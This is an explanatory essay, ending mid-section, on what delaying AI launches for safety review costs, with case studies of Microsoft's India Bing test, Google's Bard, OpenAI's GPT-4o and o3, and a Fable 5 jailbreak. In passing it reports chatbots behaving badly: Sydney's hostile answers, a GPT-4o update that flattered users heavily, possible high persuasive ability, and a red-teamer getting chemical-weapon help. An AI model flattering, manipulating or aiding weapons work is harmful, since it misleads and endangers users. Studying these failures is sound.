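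The right comparison is between the company's revenue with and without the new model. AI companies don't publish this difference, but prices give some idea of it. Simon Willison noted in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026) that OpenAI charged developers twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6, once he allowed for a change in how it divides text into tokens. If customers moved half of their spending to a model that cost 1.4 times as much, and used it just as heavily, revenue would rise by 20%.

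Several things could make the real increase smaller. Customers on fixed subscriptions don't pay by the token, and others may keep the older model for simple work. A better model may need fewer attempts. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) argues that you can tell almost nothing about what a task costs from the price per token when an AI agent repeats its steps dozens of times and starts again when it fails. The new model may also need more computing for each answer, and some of the extra revenue would then pay for accelerators that the company could have used to serve the old one. But a much better model may bring in customers who wouldn't have bought the old one at any price.

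For a company of Anthropic's size in mid-2026, a model that raised revenue by 2% would bring in an extra $2.5 million a day, or $35 million over two weeks. A 10% increase would bring in $12.6 million a day, or $176 million over two weeks. Both two-week totals are far larger than the $1.7 million to $4.8 million that the accelerators cost in the launch-delay example. In a full standstill, the cost of idle accelerators is closer to the lost revenue. The $84 million of idle time at $2.50 an hour equals the revenue lost by delaying a model that would raise revenue by 4.8%, and the $242 million at $7.19 an hour corresponds to a 13.7% increase.

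An ordinary launch delay therefore gives executives good reason to worry about sales and relatively little reason to worry about idle hardware, although the company may need revenue from those sales to pay for the hardware.

### Does a new model have only a few months to earn its money?

The calculation so far has treated revenue from the delayed weeks as lost, but some of it may only be late. If a model sells well for six months after its launch, whenever that is, a two-week delay moves those six months back and costs the company little more than the interest on the delayed revenue. If a rival's better model is going to end that period of strong sales on a fixed date, the company permanently loses two weeks of those sales.

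Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, took the second view in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that frontier models are enormously expensive to train and that companies recover much of the expense "in the few post-release months that they are broadly available," before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens this period.

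Ball was writing about delays imposed by the government. Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball objected that nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to do to get permission for a general release. He called the risks of frontier models serious, thought it probably prudent to err on the side of caution in a public release, and wanted independent auditors to check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. He did not argue that companies should shorten their own safety reviews. He said that he would soon work for OpenAI and that the essay did not represent its views. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that OpenAI had hired him as head of strategic futures.

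There is good evidence that competitors arrive quickly. In the summer of 2026, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released much cheaper competing models within eight days, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Developers also replace their own models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and began the limited release of GPT-5.6 about nine weeks later. If GPT-5.5 had launched two weeks late and its successor had still arrived on time, GPT-5.5 would have lost more than a fifth of its time as OpenAI's best model. OpenAI would have lost a smaller share of its revenue, because customers would have kept paying for GPT-5.4 during the delay.

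It is less clear that margins shrink as soon as rivals appear. In a PitchBook comparison, list prices on 17 July 2026 ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $25 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and $50 for its Mythos 5. Anthropic evidently thought it could keep charging about six times Meta's price for Opus 4.8 after Meta's model came out. List prices don't show how much anyone bought, but the investment firm Activant Capital reports that revenue is concentrating sharply in closed models, the kind Anthropic and OpenAI sell, even though open models process more tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Customers seem willing to pay extra for the best models for longer than Ball's account suggests, provided that the same few companies keep producing them.

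This leaves a more defensible version of Ball's argument, that a company has to stay near the front but can release any particular model a few weeks late. thomaaaskirk similarly argues in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that a company that stops improving will lose customers, because they can easily switch to another AI company. Yet Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter because its revenue was growing faster than all its costs, including training. Easy switching also limits the damage from a short delay, since customers who leave for a better model can return just as easily when the delayed one comes out. Large businesses with annual contracts may be an exception if the delay falls when they are choosing a supplier.

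The training costs Ball mentions are sunk, like the rent, because the company has already spent the money by the time a model is ready for release. They can't be a reason to launch this week instead of next week. The company should compare the revenue and risk it expects from each date, and the result is the same whether the model cost $100 million or $10 billion to train. A large training bill does matter to investors deciding whether to pay for the next model.

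The essay's second argument is more directly about accelerators. Ball wrote that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred or so companies that the government might allow to use a model. He feared that lasting restrictions would leave the United States with far more computing capacity than it could legally sell, and that a market panic could spread from AI to the energy and manufacturing projects that depend on it. This is a reasonable concern about restrictions with no end date, but it hardly applies to a safety review of a few weeks, which doesn't change the number of eventual customers.

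### The cost of launching too early

Skipping two weeks of review also carries a risk, and the suspension of Fable 5 gives some idea of how to estimate its cost. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June after the government's order, and restored it on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The newsletter attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak that had been dealt with by the time the model returned.

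Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Suppose two more weeks of review had uncovered the jailbreak and given Anthropic time to fix it. The model would have launched on 23 June and stayed on sale, and Anthropic would have gained a net five days of sales. However, there is no evidence that a longer review would have satisfied the government. A week after the suspension, Transformer wrote that it was unclear how severe the jailbreak was, whether it was a jailbreak at all, and whether the administration was acting out of concern for security or dislike of Anthropic.

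A company that holds a two-week review is certain to lose 14 days of the new model's sales. If it skips the review, it loses 19 days of sales if the model then has to be withdrawn. Even if the review would catch every such problem, it saves more sales than it loses only when the chance of a withdrawal is above 14 in 19, or 74%. Few launches are that risky, so a company that counts only days on sale will nearly always decide to launch without the review.

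The answer changes once the company includes the other costs of a failure: customers whose products stop working without notice, lawsuits, new restrictions, and harm done with the model before anyone withdraws it. If the delay costs $176 million, as in the example of a model that raises revenue by 10%, and a serious failure would cost the company $2 billion, the review is worth the delay if it lowers the probability of that failure by at least 8.8 percentage points. That threshold is too high for the public if much of the harm falls on people the company will never have to compensate. This is one reason someone other than the company's sales managers should decide how long a review takes.

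Delay can also reduce safety. Ball argues that companies learn to design good safeguards only by watching large numbers of people use their models, and that Anthropic could have improved Fable 5's restrictions quickly if the model had stayed available. Developers do discover weaknesses after a launch that their testers missed. But a company can gain much of this experience from a limited release. The argument is also weakest for the most dangerous capabilities, because the first serious misuse may do the damage the safeguards were meant to prevent.

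Oil companies also pay for expensive equipment by the day. BP leased the Deepwater Horizon rig for about $500,000 a day. When its Macondo well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the well was roughly six weeks behind schedule, which added about $21 million in rent. The US National Commission on the disaster reported in January 2011 that many of the decisions by BP, Halliburton and Transocean that made a blowout more likely had clearly saved those companies significant time and money. The Commission left open whether the savings were the purpose of those decisions, and its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had said two months earlier that his team had not seen a single instance of anyone knowingly choosing savings over safety. The Commission did conclude that BP lacked adequate controls to ensure its key decisions were safe. A fully idle cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs at least twelve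 times as much per day as the rig did. But the rig could not start its next well until it had finished with Macondo, whereas an AI company can usually give its cluster another job while the reviewers finish their work.

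## Microsoft's and Google's first chatbot launches, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft and Google released their first ChatGPT-style chatbots about six weeks apart, in February and March 2023. Safety review failed at both companies. Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board that reviewed such models had approved it. Google released its chatbot, Bard, to the public after its own reviewers had concluded that it wasn't ready.

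### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

By early 2023, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and planned to build OpenAI's technology into a wide range of products (Fortune, 2023). A new OpenAI model could therefore reach the public through either company. The two had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before either company released them.

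Microsoft explained the arrangement to the British government in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product such as Bing. The reviewers' job included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had already used them for several models, including GPT-4.

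The people in the India trial were using a real search engine, so a harmful answer would have reached them just as it would after a full launch. This weakens the argument Microsoft might make that a limited trial is preparation for a deployment and doesn't need the same approval.

### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo made the test public in June 2024, two months after resigning from OpenAI, where he had worked on governance and forecast AI progress. He told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. As an example, he said Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that he had been told it did so without the safety board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4. If it did, Bing's users would have been talking to the model while OpenAI was still examining it, because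 OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, after about six months of testing.

According to Kokotajlo, the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Fortune found that at least one user in India had received hostile answers months before Roose's conversation with the chatbot in February 2023, in which it called itself Sydney and told him it loved him. This fits Kokotajlo's account but doesn't show which model gave the hostile answers, because Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for years.

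The safety board apparently had no chance to ask for anything before the test began, so it is hard to say what the safety staff asked for. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. But Madhyamam is retelling a 2026 New Yorker investigation, and it doesn't specify who at OpenAI gave the advice or whether they gave it for safety reasons. It also reports that OpenAI's leadership didn't know about the test at the time. Both claims can be true only if the advice came from staff who didn't tell the leadership.

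OpenAI's directors, who supervised Altman and were separate from the safety board, also found out late. According to Madhyamam, one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly know how well those processes worked. She said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, a remark that Silicon UK also reported.

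Toner was speaking generally, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a specific case. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Although the directors had the power to dismiss Altman, they couldn't hold him to the safety board's decisions without knowing what they were.

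### How Microsoft's account changed

In February 2023, when Sydney was in the news, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". In June 2024, its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests Kokotajlo described did not use GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board reviewed and approved it.

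Microsoft later withdrew its denial of the secret testing, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan noted in a 2024 letter to Altman. Madhyamam dates the reversal to 2026, after the New Yorker's investigation, but the lawmakers' letter is older. Microsoft may simply have confirmed to the New Yorker what it had already conceded.

Shaw's mention of a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. Perhaps the processes came first and the board took its final form later. The timing matters because Microsoft could have broken a rule in 2022 only if one already applied to it, and its statement to the British government suggests that one did.

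Kokotajlo was right about the main fact of the India test, but outsiders learned this only because Microsoft, which had at first denied his claim, changed its answer. The claim looked weak when he made it. On the day the Times published its article, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the test his only specific complaint, and noted that the complaint rested on what "some employees believed" and that Microsoft denied it. This was a fair reading of the evidence then available.

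OpenAI also seems to have had doubts about the full launch of Bing's chatbot in February 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, but OpenAI's warning may not have been a recommendation to wait, and by Shaw's account the formal reviewers had approved this launch.

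### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's legal team had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's review. OpenAI announced the model, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. The Wall Street Journal based its report of Altman's claim on a screenshot, purportedly of Murati's Slack messages, and Windows Central relayed the report. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the claim.

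Murati later gave a similar account under oath, in a video deposition shown in May 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. The article doesn't name the model, but the details match the Journal's report about GPT-4 Turbo.

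Going by the Slack message, Altman's position was that the lawyers considered a review unnecessary. The company's senior lawyer and its chief technology officer both contradicted him. Murati now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which is a reason for some caution, but the message, if genuine, predates that company.

The trial didn't resolve who was right about the review, because Musk's lawsuit concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected the lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

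If Murati is right, OpenAI's chief executive gave a false reason for skipping a safety review. Her testimony doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo launched without one, or that anyone on the safety board objected to the model.

### Google's risk evaluation of Bard

Google had done much of the research behind modern chatbots but hadn't released one to consumers when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Employees said the company had been cautious about the technology's power and the ethics of building it into search. Their account comes from Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on 18 current and former workers and internal documents.

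In December 2022, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red" over the new competition and became more willing to take risks. According to the employees, the leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, whose job was to uphold Google's AI principles.

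Google scored its products in several categories to decide whether to release them. Gennai told the group that engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough. A company can reasonably accept some imperfection in an early product, but the change since November was a rival's success, and Bloomberg reports no new evidence that bias did less harm than Google had thought.

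Employees who tried Bard before its release found serious faults. One wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its advice on scuba diving would probably result in serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

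In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

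By her own account, the leaders received a different document from the one her team had written, and it listed more risks. Bloomberg doesn't report whether that version kept the reviewers' conclusion that Bard wasn't ready. This matters more than the number of risks listed, because leaders who see a safeguard against each risk may approve a launch they would have stopped after reading that the reviewers opposed it.

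Google spokesman Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes. Employees said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in Google's cloud business and in areas such as biometrics and children's features.

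Some Google employees thought that the company had checked Bard sufficiently and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. SiliconANGLE (2023) pointed out that ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot also sounded authoritative when they were wrong. Another unreliable chatbot might therefore have added little to the risks the public already faced. That is an argument for accepting the risk, but it doesn't refute the reviewers' finding that Bard could cause harm.

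### Rivals, launch dates and the compute bill

According to Bloomberg's sources, Google was under pressure because it wanted to put generative AI into millions of phones and homes before OpenAI and Microsoft could. Its core business was also under threat, since Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices. Bloomberg doesn't mention compute costs as a reason for the hurry.

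The evidence about Microsoft's motives is weaker. Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence, and Warren and Trahan cited reports that OpenAI's leaders had put profits before safety. These accusations concern OpenAI's general conduct and don't explain why Microsoft started this test without waiting for approval. Roose's article doesn't mention compute costs as a source of pressure either.

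Competition for search users is a much better explanation than compute costs for the hurry to launch both chatbots. Bard and Bing's chatbot were free to use, so each launch required more inference without bringing in subscription revenue. Google or Microsoft could have kept those accelerators for other work by waiting, so the cost of running the hardware alone would have been a mild reason to delay. Microsoft also wanted a return on its investment in OpenAI, some of which paid for computing, but Kokotajlo didn't connect this with the India test.

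### Why Bard is the better evidence of an overruled recommendation

At Google, reviewers submitted an evaluation that reached a definite conclusion, and the company launched the product anyway. Gennai confirmed in a statement that the evaluation existed and that she escalated an analysis based on it. She disputes only who made the decision. The main weakness in this evidence is that Bloomberg's sources for the reviewers' conclusion are anonymous. Senior leaders also may never have seen that conclusion.

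The best-supported fact about Microsoft's test in India is that it ran without the safety board's approval. The board had made no recommendation, so Microsoft bypassed it rather than overruling it. If the reported advice against the test came from safety staff, Microsoft would have overruled them, but the evidence for that advice is too indirect to rely on heavily.

Bypassing a safety review can be more dangerous than overruling it, because the product may reach users before anyone has examined the risks. A bypass is also harder to investigate afterwards. Google employees could describe their reviewers' evaluation to a journalist, but the India test became public only when a former OpenAI employee disclosed it more than a year later, and Microsoft at first denied his account.

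## GPT-4o: safety tests done in a week, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 after spending about a week testing it for catastrophic risks. Safety staff asked for more time and didn't get it. They expected the model to pass, however, whereas the reviewers of Google's Bard had concluded that Bard was unsafe.

### A launch date set before the tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had chosen a launch date in May. Its sources were three anonymous people familiar with the launch and a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs the safety tests. According to the report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, the team member saw that the schedule would be tight and discussed it in April with company leaders, including Murati. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned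 up anything alarming.

A few weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests so it could start as soon as it received the model. It arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time to analyse the results.

Before the tests began, OpenAI invited its employees to a party to celebrate the launch. The testers then completed their evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. A source in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) instead said that teams had nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish on time.

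### What the tests covered

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, a month after it announced GPT-4 Turbo. The version then in force covered persuasion, cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI had said it wouldn't release a model it rated "high" or "critical" in any of these areas. The tests in the compressed week were meant to determine whether GPT-4o had reached either rating.

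Staff had good reason to think a big jump in GPT-4o's ability to help with weapons or hacking was unlikely, because it only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Its main new ability was holding a spoken conversation, and OpenAI gave itself longer to test that. It held back some audio features at launch, and in July The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that safety tests had delayed the voice function until the autumn.

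More than 100 outside red-teamers tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June, mostly focusing on voice. OpenAI reported that an early version refused 83% of the requests to identify a speaker by voice that it should have refused, and the deployed version refused 98%. OpenAI had begun this work before the launch, so the delay doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the voice team evidently had time to find and correct faults.

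The "one week" refers to the Preparedness tests, not all the safety work on GPT-4o, so comparing it with the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 would exaggerate the change. A fairer baseline would be the time the preparedness team had planned for the same tests, which neither the Post nor Fortune reported. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. Until then, outsiders had little information beyond the company's summary of the results.

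### Did the process fail?

One of the Post's anonymous sources complained that OpenAI had planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," the source said.

The preparedness team member disagreed, saying that a week had been enough to complete the tests and that his team had the full support of top executives. But he also called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. He recalled that after the launch "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

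None of these accounts disputes that OpenAI compressed the tests, but they disagree about whether this did any harm. The fallback plan is the best argument that it didn't, because a bad result could still have changed which version the public received. The plan also makes the party look less damning, since OpenAI would have had a launch to celebrate either way. But it could work only if the team finished the tests and understood the results before 13 May. Kahn and colleagues reported that the safety team had preliminarily judged the model safe to launch, but that the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" by that date. This conflicts with the team member's claim that the tests were complete.

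The evidence indicates that OpenAI shortened a review and refused a request for more time. The testers had made no safety finding against the model when it launched, so the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI overruled one, which Google appears to have done with Bard.

### The later result on persuasion

After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, which covers how well a model can change people's views or get them to do something. On 27 September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported on the rushed launch, and Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarised the article. Four days later, Kahn and colleagues wrote that several sources had independently confirmed aspects of the Journal's timeline. According to one source, the researcher told colleagues that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion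 instead of the "medium" that OpenAI had announced.

Under OpenAI's rule, a high rating before the launch would have prevented the release. In its August system card, OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended "borderline medium", which suggests that the group saw the model as close to the bottom of the medium range. The researcher's result would have raised the rating by about one level.

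OpenAI told Fortune that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and didn't reflect the model's real risk. This may well be true, since persuasion is hard to measure and OpenAI was new to measuring it. But the reply that Fortune published included no explanation of the flaw. OpenAI also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is a weak argument about persuasion, because someone misled by a chatbot may never find out.

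Even if the later result was wrong, OpenAI had to settle the question after the model was already in public use. With a few more weeks before launch, the researchers could have compared the two sets of tests while the fallback plan was still available.

### Why the date didn't move

Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, according to Fortune's source. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date couldn't change. This was largely because OpenAI had scheduled its own event for 13 May to draw attention away from the new AI features Google was due to present at its I/O conference the next day.

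OpenAI denied this and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with the account of a member of its own preparedness team, who described fitting the tests around a date the team had not chosen.

None of these sources gives the cost of computing as a reason for the hurry. GPT-4o was much faster than GPT-4 Turbo and half the price for developers, so it probably needed fewer accelerators to answer each request. OpenAI may therefore have had a reason to switch customers to it quickly and free some accelerators. This is only an inference from the price, and a cheaper model also attracts more use. The date of Google's conference explains the choice of 13 May much better.

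Investor pressure is clearer in the launch of OpenAI's next major model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Kahn and colleagues reported that many teams under Murati thought o1 wasn't ready, and that some staff considered it not safe enough to release. Their source said that Altman pushed for a quick launch anyway, largely to impress potential investors in a funding round of up to $7 billion, and that the teams' objections were overruled. Held had promised more time for testing only two months before the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely.

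OpenAI was then losing billions of dollars a year, partly because of computing costs, so the money it was raising would help pay for accelerators. The same is true of its 2026 funding round. But Fortune's source said Altman was eager to prove that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors, and didn't mention computing costs.

### The test week in court

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 and that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning of Google's plans. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who demanded more time for red-teaming.

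The Raines base these claims partly on press reports, but they go further than the Post or Fortune did. Fortune's source said Murati refused the extra time, and neither report describes Altman personally overruling the GPT-4o testers. Other plaintiffs have since repeated the allegation, including in two Tech Justice Law filings, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Both quote the same anonymous remark about the party, so the added lawsuits provide little new evidence about what happened that week.

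It is also uncertain whether more testing time would have helped Adam Raine. The compressed tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, not what ChatGPT might tell a distressed teenager over several months. The Raines have a better argument about how OpenAI tested for self-harm. Citing the system card for GPT-5, a later model, they say that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. Two more weeks of single-message tests would presumably have produced the same score. More time might have led someone to design a test with longer conversations, but nothing in the complaint shows that anyone had proposed one in May 2024.

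OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy and denied responsibility for the harm the Raines allege. According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, the company said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

The lawsuits are still at an early stage. A San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them in February 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that the Raines' case is one of them. In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. Families were still filing new suits in October, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death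 Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* described the allegations in one of them as unproven and contested. If the plaintiffs obtain OpenAI's internal messages, they may be able to show who set the launch date and whether anyone mentioned the cost of waiting.

### Jan Leike and the 20% promise

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI within days of the GPT-4o launch. He had led its Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left the same week. The team of about 25 people studied how to control future AI systems smarter than humans. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

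When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to this. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra GPUs in between, but it routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

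The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Whether this broke the promise of 20% depends on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The reported share would fit the last reading. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's capacity had later doubled, 20% of the old total would have been 10% of the new one. But OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, so it never reached a fourth year. The company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm, according to Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

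OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. In reply to Leike's posts, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development more than theoretical work about future ones.

The refused requests are direct evidence that safety researchers had to compete with the rest of OpenAI for the same accelerators. OpenAI had the chips, but its leaders preferred to use them for something else. Kahn's sources didn't say which projects received them, though Leike's remark about "shiny products" suggests they went to product work. The shortage affected long-term research. The people testing GPT-4o lacked time, but neither the Post nor Fortune reported that they lacked accelerators.

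Other researchers at OpenAI also had to fight for computing power. Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, wrote in 2024 that he and a colleague had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1." Unlike that project, which led to a product OpenAI could sell, Superalignment had no product to offer. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped coming to work. They said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win an argument over its share of computing power, although one source said the shortage had been there from the start.

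## OpenAI's o3 and the withdrawn GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing complained that the company was giving testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI was about to launch o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Later that month, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that OpenAI had to withdraw it. OpenAI then admitted that some of its testers had sensed a problem before the update was released.

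### Days for o3, six months for GPT-4

The Financial Times published complaints about OpenAI's safety testing on 11 April, five days before OpenAI launched o3. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources said staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate OpenAI's models, and that testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week.

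Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person familiar with the testing of o3 as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The same person called the hurry reckless and blamed it on demand for the new models.

By comparison, GPT-4 had about six months of testing before its release in March 2023. Another of the newspaper's sources said that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. On o3's schedule, they might not have found them until after the model's release.

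Andrew White, a chemical engineer on GPT-4's red team, told the Financial Times (2023) that he had used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found somewhere to have the compound made. OpenAI blocked such answers before the general release. It isn't clear whether this was the discovery that took two months.

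Six months is a generous baseline because some of that time went into improving the model. Staff told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI had spent the period fine-tuning GPT-4 for safety and ease of use. OpenAI was also organising expert tests of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) describes as months of work. By 2025 OpenAI could reuse many tests and had automated others. Some reduction was therefore reasonable, but better tools alone seem unlikely to explain a fall from months to days.

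The Financial Times' sources said the pressure came from competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with, and Investing.com adds the Chinese company DeepSeek. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) also describes a race. All three articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate it.

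None of the articles mentions the cost of accelerators as a reason for the hurry. The complaint about fewer resources could include computing power, but the articles don't specify. They also don't report that OpenAI refused a specific request for more time, whereas GPT-4o's testers had pleaded with Murati for more time in May 2024.

### What METR and Apollo could test

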